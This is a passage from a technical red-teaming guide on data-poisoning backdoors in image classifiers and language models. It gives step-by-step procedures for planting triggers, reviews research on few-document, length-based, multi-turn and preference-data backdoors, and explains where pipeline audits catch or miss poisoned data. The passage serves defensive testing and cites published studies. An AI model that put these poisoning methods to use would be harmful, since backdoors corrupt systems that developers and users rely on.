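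The slope formula shows why clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples. If the attacker stamps the patch on images of deer already labelled "deer", the model can classify them from the animal itself. Then p(x) is high, 1 − p(x) is small, and the patch gets little weight. Dey and Islam describe how clean-label attackers alter the image to make the trigger the easiest feature to learn.

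A fixed patch is the best first test because it is the easiest trigger to plant and to understand. But Vassilev and colleagues note that most defences were designed for fixed patterns, so a pipeline that catches the patch may still miss other kinds of trigger. The team should then test whichever harder trigger the attacker it is imitating could realistically use.

### Which libraries are current in 2026

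Stamping and relabelling take only a few lines of code, so a library mainly saves work on measurement and record-keeping. SecML-Torch 1.4, the version available in April 2026, has built-in backdoor and label-flip attacks for models in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework.

The main alternative is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which covers poisoning and several other kinds of attack. IBM started ART and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. In June 2026 the latest version was still 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Versions up to that one have a critical flaw, listed in releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. One component loads model files unsafely, which could let a malicious file run code on the tester's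 machine. ART users should avoid that component and keep untrusted model files away from it.

SecML-Torch's predecessor, SecML, looks less active. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded no code changes between June and November 2025.

### The procedure

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is good for practicing the test before using company data. A classifier trains on it in minutes, and planting errors in it harms nobody.

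1. Train five models on clean data with different seeds, using the settings the poisoned runs will use.
2. Choose a target class and a trigger. Check that the trigger doesn't already occur in clean images, and show it to the clean models to measure the clean floor.
3. Choose poisoning rates the imitated attacker could reach, plus one or two higher ones.
4. Select the images, then stamp and relabel them. SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.poisoning package* accepts either a share to poison or a list of chosen images. The list is better, because the team can match it to the ledger.
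5. Look at a sample of stamped images as the model will receive them, after all resizing, cropping and other processing.
6. Retrain from the same starting point as in the clean runs, again with five seeds.
7. Measure clean accuracy and recall by class on the untouched test set.
8. Stamp the trigger on every test image that isn't already in the target class, and measure the attack success rate.
9. Repeat with several near-triggers, changing one property at a time, such as position, colour or size.

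If the attack adds the trigger to only one source class, the team should also test the trigger on other classes. For example, if the training set contains patched trucks but no patched frogs, the model may or may not classify a patched frog as a deer, the target class. Testing this shows defenders how widely the backdoor applies.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the team uses all 60,000 MNIST training images. The trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom-right corner, and the target label is "0". The team adds the trigger to 600 images of other digits and relabels them "0", a poisoning rate of 1%. The 10,000 test images include 980 zeros, which leaves 9,020 images for the triggered test. In these invented results, clean accuracy averages 99.0% for the clean models and 98.9% for the poisoned ones.

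| What the 9,020 test images carry | Clean models answer "0" | Poisoned models answer "0" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The trigger | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| White 4 × 4 square, bottom-left corner | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Grey 4 × 4 square, bottom-right corner | 0.1% | 64.0% |
| White 2 × 2 square, bottom-right corner | 0.1% | 37.0% |

The attack success rate is 98.0%, or 97.8 points above the floor, so the backdoor works. Near-trigger accuracy is 98.5% for the wrong corner, but only 36% for the grey square and 63% for the small one. The models have mostly learned to respond to something bright in the bottom-right corner. A team that tested only the wrong corner would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger. A stain or scanning mark in the bottom-right corner could also activate it.

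Leaving the 980 zeros in the test would have made little difference here. If the models classified all of them as "0", the measured rate would be 98.2%. But with a weak backdoor that works 10% of the time, including the zeros would give a measured rate of 18.8%, nearly double the true rate.

The SecML-Torch tutorial makes this mistake. It stamps a white square on all 1,000 of its test digits, with "1" as the target label, and reports a 43% success rate. But 126 of those digits are already ones. If the model classified all 126 as "1", the attack succeeded on 304 of the other 874 images, or 35%. The tutorial's text also gives the poisoning rate as 10%, while its code sets it to 20%.

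The tutorial's model is a poor test subject because it trained for only one pass over 10,000 images and reached only 63.3% clean accuracy. A low attack success rate on a model like this isn't evidence that the network resists backdoors.

### When the test misleads

Preprocessing can remove the trigger. A common training script for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each image and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window. For a 3 × 3 patch in the corner, 25 of the 81 possible windows contain the whole patch, and 32 (about 40%) contain none of it. A truck image that loses its patch this way still has the label "deer", so it acts as an ordinary label flip. This weakens the backdoor and may also lower clean accuracy.

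A team using a library can easily overlook whether the trigger is added before or after preprocessing. In the SecML-Torch tutorial, the code stamps a patch onto images after the dataset's processing. If that processing included random cropping, the patch would never be cropped and the test would overstate the risk. To imitate an attacker who supplies image files, the team has to stamp the files before the pipeline reads them. If normal processing then destroys the trigger, that is a valid finding about the pipeline, but only for triggers of that kind.

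A trigger can also fool a clean model, as the poetry trigger did. Seddik and Seddik give a formula for this in their two-class model. With no poisoning at all, the attack success rate is

Φ(−S − αTρ)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, S is how far apart the classes are, αT is the size of the trigger relative to the natural variation in the data, and ρ is the trigger's alignment with the difference between the classes. A negative ρ means the trigger makes the source class look more like the target. With S = 1.5, the clean model is 93.3% accurate. A trigger with ρ = 0 succeeds 6.7% of the time, which is the ordinary error rate. If αTρ is −3, the success rate rises to 93.3%, even though nobody has planted a backdoor.

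Image triggers can also have this effect, though it is milder. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on road signs, the untampered network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. This drop is far too small to explain their backdoor results, but large enough to distort a test of a weak attack.

The last problem arises when the model already confuses the source class with the target class, as with dogs and cats. The clean floor then raises the attack success rate and lowers near-trigger accuracy. Even if a wrong patch has no effect, the model still labels about 6% of the dogs as cats, so near-trigger accuracy can't be much above 94%. A first test is much easier to interpret if it uses a pair with a floor near zero.

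### Planting a trigger with labels alone

To imitate an administrator who can edit labels but no photographs, the team can use FLIP, the label-only backdoor by Jha and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. The attacker trains *expert models* on conventionally backdoored data, with stamped and relabelled images, and saves their parameters along the way.
2. The attacker gives each clean image a *soft label*, a set of probabilities such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Starting from an expert's saved parameters, a program compares one training step on the stamped images with one step on their clean versions and the soft labels. It adjusts the soft labels until the two steps nearly match.
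3. Ordinary datasets need a single label per image, so the attacker rounds. The images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class get that class as their new label, and the rest keep their correct labels.

A model can learn to respond to a trigger pattern that never appears in its training images. Training changes only the model's parameters, and a batch of clean images with carefully chosen wrong labels can change them in nearly the same way as a batch of images stamped with the trigger.

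Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10: a faint wave across the image, small patches in all four corners, and three altered pixels. The clean accuracy figure is for the wave trigger.

| Flipped labels | Clean accuracy | Success, wave | Success, four patches | Success, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
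| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. A three-pixel trigger is hard to plant by changing labels alone, although Gu and colleagues needed only one pixel when they could also edit the images. Success also depends on the network. With the wave trigger and 1,500 flipped labels, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time on VGG-19, another image classifier, when the attacker had optimised the labels for that network.

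The attacker doesn't need to know which network the company will train. Labels optimised for ResNet-32, the small network behind the results above, still achieved 98% success on the larger ResNet-18. Access to the images matters more, and the attack weakened as Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a smaller share of them. An administrator who receives the full delivery has all of them.

The replication by Dey and Islam matched the wave result, with about 99.7% success, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The wave also had 94% to 99% success on three other pairs of classes, so the result isn't specific to the truck and deer classes.

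They attribute their patch result of 32.4%, against the published 99.9%, to having stamped a patch in only one corner, while the published figure was for patches in all four. This is plausible, especially since clean accuracy was almost identical, at 89.94% and 89.91%. But they didn't report a run with all four patches, which would have settled the question. If the attack had optimised the labels for four patches, the 32.4% is a near-trigger result that measures how often a quarter of the trigger is enough.

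The same idea works in distillation, where a company trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoored teacher didn't pass on its backdoor when the student saw only clean images; the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time. But a version of FLIP that keeps the soft labels instead of rounding them did plant a backdoor. So a company that distils models from outside suppliers can't assume that using clean images protects it. A red team can test this by replacing the teacher's outputs in an isolated copy.

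## Testing language models with a planted trigger

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a language model can produce any text, so the red team has to decide which behaviour to plant. Triggers are also more varied, because the model reads a whole conversation, including its own earlier answers.

### Triggers and targets in text

The simplest text trigger is a fixed phrase or an unusual string of characters. A topic can also be a trigger, as in Kaplan's backdoor, which was activated by confidential drug-research data. Other triggers depend on where a word appears, such as in the model's previous answer, or on the length of the input.

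| Target behaviour | How to score it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | An odd string may disrupt a clean model too |
| Switch to another language | Language detector | A foreign-looking trigger may cause a switch by itself |
| Wrong class | Comparison with the correct label | High clean floor if there are few classes |
| Compliance with harmful requests | A person or another model judges each answer | The test produces harmful text |

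Gibberish and a switch to another language are the best target behaviors for a test, because both are easy to score and neither produces text that could hurt anyone if it leaked. The language switch demands more of the model than gibberish does, because the output must still make sense in the new language, such as German.

Both targets also work at any stage of training. Souly and colleagues point out that harmful compliance works as a target only after safety training. Before then, a model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful request like any other, so the trigger has no refusal to remove.

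### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of how much data the model was trained on.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. Each of these eight set-ups received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and they trained every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

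Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The team tested each model on 300 new passages.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor was about as strong in the larger model, even though the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller. It also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

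The earlier calculation for image triggers suggests why. Only poisoned examples increase the weight that links the trigger to the attacker's output, so in a single pass through the data, the total increase depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on the amount of clean text between them. Real networks, however, use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training can still weaken the backdoor.

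### Tests on existing models

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with less compute using Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

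Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. This is plausible because common training methods limit how far parameters move in one step, so extra poisoned examples in the same batch are partly wasted.

In a related test on three saved copies of the model, clean accuracy didn't change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat just after the poisoning, then recovered almost completely with further clean training. A team that measures near-trigger accuracy immediately after planting the backdoor may therefore overestimate how easily it could be set off by accident later.

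Attack success declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The rate of decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, Souly and colleagues draw no general rule. A red team can't predict how long a backdoor will last from its initial strength.

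The fine-tuning experiments used two models that already followed instructions. The team trained the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

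The second was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They fitted this formula to the results, with m poisoned examples out of n:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

According to the formula, increasing n a hundredfold raises the m needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula is more useful for showing this trend than for planning a test, because it can underestimate how many poisoned examples are needed. With 1,000 examples, it predicts that 32 poisoned ones are enough for 80% success. The experiments needed more, perhaps because the 0.9 in the formula is rounded.

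The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning mostly wore off, and poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate had fallen by then. A team that adds its planted examples to the end of a file should check that the pipeline shuffles the data, or it may wrongly conclude that the pipeline is safe.

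### What the result leaves open

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for a given behaviour and training method. They did not show that 250 documents can plant any behaviour. They didn't test numbers between 100 and 250 in the 72-model experiment, and the language switch in GPT-3.5-Turbo needed fewer than 100.

The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the planted behaviours were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes both points, and notes that getting a model to output gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

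The study also does not show that such a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and attack success fell almost to zero. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, so it tested the backdoor more severely than most assistants' training would.

### Does more clean data help?

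Three papers from 2026 bear on these gaps, although none repeats the 72-model experiment.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour and a complete training pipeline. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean demonstrations, clean preference data and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was producing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

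The backdoor survived all three stages in the 4-billion-parameter model. The agent issued the command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Models trained without poisoned data never issued it.

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)³², so a q of 8% gives 93%. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates in other papers, which are usually based on single attempts. They are still relevant to an agent that encounters the same trigger many times a day.

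The attack's success rate was low right after the first stage of training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and rose sharply once it had. A team that tested the model only after the first stage would have missed most of the backdoor's effect.

Hu and colleagues also used the rare string with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, and the final agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents is a poor guide to how many a complex behaviour needs. But this was a single run, and because the amount of clean text was fixed, it doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

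*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. But when the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

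Longer training doesn't explain the change. The model still produced no German after the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone, and 20 times as many poisoned lists gave a success rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned.

The explanation Clarke and colleagues offer is that the poisoned lists alone don't reveal whether the German goes with the name or with the number task. A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is s·u + v, where u is the weight on the task, v is the weight on the name and s is how much stronger the task's signal is than the name's. The poisoned lists require

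s·u + v = 1

If training keeps the weights small by minimising u² + v², then v = 1/(1 + s²). With s = 3, v is 0.1, so the name has little effect when Michael asks about something else. Clean lists have the task without the name or the German, so they require s·u = 0, which leaves v = 1.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers, not only with hidden signals in lists of numbers. In an MNIST test, a team poisoned the training data with 500 patched digits from 0 to 4, all labelled "7". The patch made the model classify other digits as "7" 9.8% of the time. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

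This conflicts less than it seems to with the near-constant number. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned request with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal, so the model always had the contrast it needed, however much unrelated data they added. Together, the two results suggest that unrelated clean data has little effect on the backdoor or weakens it somewhat, while clean data that resembles the poison can strengthen it.

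The poisoned share of the training data still affects how much a model's ordinary performance suffers. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random corruption raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative rise was about C·εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. They didn't measure backdoors. A red team that also wants to know how much the poison harms ordinary performance should therefore report the poisoned share as well as the number of poisoned examples.

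### Length as a trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the number of tokens in the input, so the text needs no unusual word. The trigger can be any length above a threshold, any length within a range, or one exact length.

With 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average (a spread of 8.5 points). The attack tried to make the model choose one class in a text-classification task, and a clean model already chose that class for 25% of the inputs in the team's comparison. If that baseline also applies to the 90-sample test, poisoning raised the rate by about 66 points.

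Wen and colleagues tested what the model had learned by taking short texts and changing only the numbers that mark each token's position. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The words hadn't changed, so the model was responding to position.

Inputs one token shorter or longer than an exact target length sometimes set off the backdoor. Clean texts that happen to have the trigger length can also weaken the attack, because they have correct labels. With 100 such texts in the training data, the success rate fell to 78% for an exact-length trigger but only to 95% for a length threshold.

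A test set of short questions will never set off a backdoor that triggers only above a certain input length. The team should test both poisoned and clean models with a range of input lengths on both sides of that threshold. If the product is a chatbot, the team should also run long conversations, because an ordinary conversation can pass the threshold without any action by the attacker.

### Several triggers in one model

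In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three two-word names as triggers, using 150 poisoned examples for each. The triggers were meant to make a model choose a wrong class in tasks such as judging film reviews. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "James Bond" produced the wrong class 89.5% of the time when it was the only trigger planted and 88.2% when all three were. Across three models, each trigger's success rate alongside the others was within two percentage points of its rate alone. A name that had not been planted produced the wrong class about 20% of the time.

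A red team can save computing time by planting several triggers in one training run, but the triggers should be unrelated to one another. In the single-trigger model, "James" alone succeeded 43% of the time. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added triggers that the model represented in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar", its success rate rose to 71%. Similar triggers therefore reduce near-trigger accuracy and make it hard to assess each trigger separately.

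Reversing the trigger's two words also weakened it considerably. Near-trigger tests for a phrase should include each word alone, the words in a different order, and close substitutes.

### Triggers in the model's own answers

A backdoor can also respond to something the model wrote earlier in the conversation. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's first question leads the model to use a particular uncommon word. Once that word is in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn, so neither of the user's messages has to contain the trigger.

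The team fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The reported success rates range from 84% to 100%, but they cover only the conversations in which the model used the word. Multiplying these rates by how often the model used the word gives a lower success rate for the whole attack.

| Model | Used the word | Success when it did | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
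| Llama 2 | 60.0% | 93.8% | 56% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 31% |
| Gemma | 22.0% | 100% | 22% |

An attacker who can start new conversations will care more about the middle column, since they can keep trying until the word appears. An organisation estimating how often one conversation would go wrong needs the last column.

In the Gemma result, near-triggers also weakened refusals. The model refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary first question, but only 83% after a question that was meant to elicit the trigger word but didn't. The backdoor seems to depend partly on the questions as well as the word.

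A red team can test this kind of trigger safely by replacing Zhang and colleagues' harmful target with a switch to another language. The team should save the entire conversation, because a log of the user's messages alone wouldn't contain the trigger.

### Backdoors through preference data

Swapping which answer is marked as preferred in randomly chosen pairs weakens the model's preference, as in the earlier tests. To plant a backdoor, an attacker swaps the answers only in pairs whose prompt contains a trigger. If 250 of 50,000 pairs contain the trigger and all 250 are swapped, the poisoning rate is 0.5% overall but 100% among triggered prompts. If the attack worked perfectly, the model would reverse its preference when the trigger appears and keep its normal preference otherwise.

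An attacker who writes prompts can insert an artificial phrase as the trigger. An annotator who only marks answers can't do this, but could make a naturally occurring topic the trigger by reversing the marks whenever a prompt mentions a chosen company or subject.

Souly and colleagues cite two studies that found such attacks feasible. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data used to train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues compared attacks on several preference-learning methods, including DPO. But according to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on poisoning after the first training stage often reported only the share of data that was poisoned and didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. So there is little basis for assuming that a near-constant number of poisoned examples would be enough for preference data.

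The test depends on how the company uses the preferences. With DPO, the team can measure the backdoor directly in the finished model. With a separate reward model, the reward model must first learn to score the attacker's answer highly when the trigger is present. The trigger must then appear in the prompts used for reinforcement learning, because the language model is rewarded only for its answers to those prompts. Otherwise, the language model may never learn the backdoor.

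A harmless version of the test uses English prompts, each with one answer in English and one in German. The team marks the English answer as better in ordinary pairs and the German answer as better in triggered pairs. Before testing the language model, the team should measure the reward model's choices with and without the trigger. If only the reward model has learned the backdoor, the company still has a problem, because the language model might learn it in the next round of training if the prompts are different.

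### Poisoned examples written by agents

Writing hundreds of convincing test examples takes time, but a language-model agent can do much of the work. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an agent to choose a trigger, write the examples, revise or discard unnatural ones, and start the fine-tuning. In one test, the backdoor made models recommend a particular brand.

| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
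|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 46% | 31% |
| 50 | 66% | 74% | 63% |
| 100 | 89% | 93% | 82% |
| 200 | 96% | 94% | 95% |

With 200 examples, four sets of hand-designed attacks scored between 89% and 100% on the same models. Automation therefore didn't make the backdoor more effective here, but it required less human work. The agent's examples also received the top stealth rating of 5.00, compared with 2.00 to 3.70 for the others, partly because the method discards examples that fail its own check for naturalness.

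The low end of the table is hard to interpret because the table includes no unpoisoned model. An unpoisoned model asked about fast food may well recommend the most famous chain, so some of the 31% to 61% could have occurred without poisoning. The 200 examples were also 20% of the training data. Li and colleagues changed the number of examples and their share of the data together, so the table can't separate the two effects.

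A red team that uses an agent to write examples should choose the harmless target itself and have a person review the examples before training. The team should record every example in the ledger, including discarded ones, because a discarded file can still end up in a training folder.

### Testing a fine-tuning pipeline

The main design choice is to vary the number of planted examples and the amount of clean data separately. The table below gives invented success rates for a language-switch backdoor.

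| Planted examples | 1,000 clean | 10,000 clean | 100,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 71% | 66% | 60% |
| 100 | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Suppose the team tests a poisoning rate of 1% on a small pilot with 1,000 clean examples. It plants 10 poisoned examples, finds that the backdoor works 3% of the time, and concludes that the pipeline tolerates 1% poison. At full size, 1% means about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the backdoor works 99% of the time. Even with 100 poisoned examples, about 0.1%, it would work 94% of the time.

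A pilot with little or no clean data can also miss the danger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data resembling the poison strengthened the backdoor, in which case success would rise from left to right along a row.

The procedure for a fine-tuning pipeline is:

1. Choose a harmless target and a trigger. Search the clean data for the trigger, and for examples that already show the target behaviour.
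2. Fine-tune models on each amount of clean data with nothing planted. Show them the trigger to measure the clean floor.
3. Choose several planted numbers that the imitated attacker could supply. Combine each with at least three amounts of clean data, including the full amount the company uses.
4. Add the planted examples before the pipeline filters and shuffles its data. Keep the company's learning rate, batch size and number of passes.
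5. Repeat one combination with extra clean examples that resemble the planted ones but lack the trigger, and again with the same number of unrelated examples.
6. Train one small mixture for as many steps as the largest. This shows whether a difference between columns comes from the data or from longer training.
7. After each training stage, test new prompts with the trigger, without it and with several near-triggers.
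8. Generate several answers to each prompt. Report the share of answers that show the behaviour and, separately, the share of prompts for which at least one answer does.
9. Repeat with at least three seeds, and measure the model's ordinary abilities against those of the clean fine-tuned model.

The last step has to compare the poisoned model with the clean fine-tuned one because fine-tuning alone can damage a model. When Souly and colleagues tested three versions of Llama on 100 easy science questions, the original model got 95% right, the poisoned one 75% and the one fine-tuned without poison only 50%. A tester who compared the poisoned model only with the original would have blamed the poison for a loss that clean fine-tuning also caused.

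The full grid in the example needs 36 poisoned runs with three seeds. A team with less computing power can use all the clean data to find the smallest number of planted examples that works, then test that number with less clean data. In the invented results, the attack succeeds 60% of the time with 50 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, so the company's checks would have to catch a batch that makes up only 0.05% of the data.

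## Finding out which pipeline checks catch the planted data

Once the red team knows how much poison it takes to damage the model, it has to find out how much would get past the company's checks. It sends planted examples through a copy of the pipeline and uses the ledger to see whether each one stops at intake, annotation review, the data audit, training, evaluation or release.

### What to record at each check

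For each check, the team counts the planted examples that reached it, the planted examples it caught and the clean examples it removed by mistake. The team also records how long the check took. It counts the clean examples because a check could catch every planted example by removing all the data.

Some checks remove examples, while others only raise an alarm about a batch. After an alarm, the team should let the batch continue through the isolated copy of the pipeline so that the later checks are tested too. It should also run each check separately on the full batch to see whether the checks miss the same examples. Two checks that each catch 80% of the planted examples will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. The team should also run an untouched batch as a control.

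### Intake and annotation review

Intake checks confirm where a file came from and that nobody changed it on the way. They can catch an outsider who alters a delivery after the contractor signs it, but not an administrator who edits the labels before signing. The team should plant one batch before signing and another after.

A label count is easy to add. If an administrator at the insurer's contractor changes 4,500 labels from "torn" to "wet", the delivery has 10,500 torn parcels and 19,500 wet ones instead of the usual 15,000 of each. Anyone who compares those counts with last quarter's will notice the change. A single annotator's 500 flips give 14,500 and 15,500, which could be normal variation.

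In annotation review, a second person relabels a sample. Suppose the insurer's staff relabel 1,200 of the 60,000 photographs. They should find about 90 of the administrator's flips but only ten of the annotator's. If 5% of all labels are ordinary mistakes, the sample also contains about 60 of these, so the annotator's ten flips are easy to overlook. But all ten are among the roughly 40 sampled photographs from one annotator, where staff would normally expect two mistakes. The insurer should therefore group the errors by annotator, which requires the contractor to record who labelled each photograph. The method is less reliable if annotators collude. Jha and colleagues point out that crowd workers vary so much in quality that a group could mislabel data without anyone noticing.

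### Audits that compare an example with its label

A data audit is a program that gives every training example a suspicion score. Most audits work on *features*, the numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it. Similar images usually have similar features.

The *nearest-neighbour test* finds the k training images whose features are most similar to those of image i and measures how many have a different label:

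d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ], summed over the k neighbours j

Here y is the label in the dataset, which may be wrong. If 17 of a photograph's 20 neighbours have a different label, its score is 0.85. A natural rule is to delete every photograph that scores above 0.5. The test works less well as flips become common, because more of the neighbours' labels are wrong too. It fails if one annotator mislabels every torn parcel from a depot whose parcels look alike, because those photographs are one another's neighbours and have the same wrong label.

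*Distance to class centres* compares an image with the average of each class. Let fᵢ be the image's features, scaled to length 1, and μ_c the average features of all images labelled c, scaled in the same way. The score is

p(i) = max_c ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_yᵢ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, a measure of similarity. The score is zero if the image's own label is the best match, and positive if another class fits better. Flipped images shift the centres, so Dey and Islam also tested a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of each class farthest from its centre and then recalculates the centre.

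*Confident Learning* uses a classifier's predictions instead of distances. As Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*, the classifier must not have trained on the example it is judging, so the company trains several classifiers, each with a different part of the data held back. Every class j gets its own threshold:

tⱼ = the average predicted probability of j over all examples labelled j

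The method counts an example labelled i as belonging to j if the predicted probability of j is at least the threshold tⱼ. If several classes pass their thresholds, it picks the most probable one. For example, if photographs labelled "torn" get an average probability of 0.80 for "torn", the threshold for that class is 0.80. A photograph labelled "wet" that gets 0.85 for "torn" then counts as a torn parcel with the wrong label. The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others.

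The counts form a table of given labels against probable true labels, so a large number of torn-to-wet flips should stand out in one cell. But Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and an attacker who selects particular images breaks that assumption. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the method's results for ordinary errors in CIFAR-10 didn't match the errors that people recognise, so a person should look at a sample of flagged examples before the company deletes them.

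### Audits that look for an unusual group

Other audits search the examples under a single label for a minority that the model represents differently. They were designed for trigger attacks, in which the stamped images share a feature that the rest of the class lacks.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class's features vary most. Let R(xᵢ) be the features of example i, R̄ the class average and v that direction, as a vector of length 1. The score is

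τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones, they spread the class out along the line between the two groups, so v points roughly along that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. When the team added mislabelled, stamped planes to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures this spread, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

The method provably separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. At ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The method may also work at smaller distances, but the condition shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

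The defender then deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. In tests by Tran and colleagues, this usually removed most or all of the poisoned images and brought attack success to within one percentage point of a clean model's. But the defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of program code.

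The method is much weaker when stamped images aren't clearly separate from the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack designed to hide the trigger from anyone inspecting the training data. The poisoned class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew which class it was and flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of those were poisoned.

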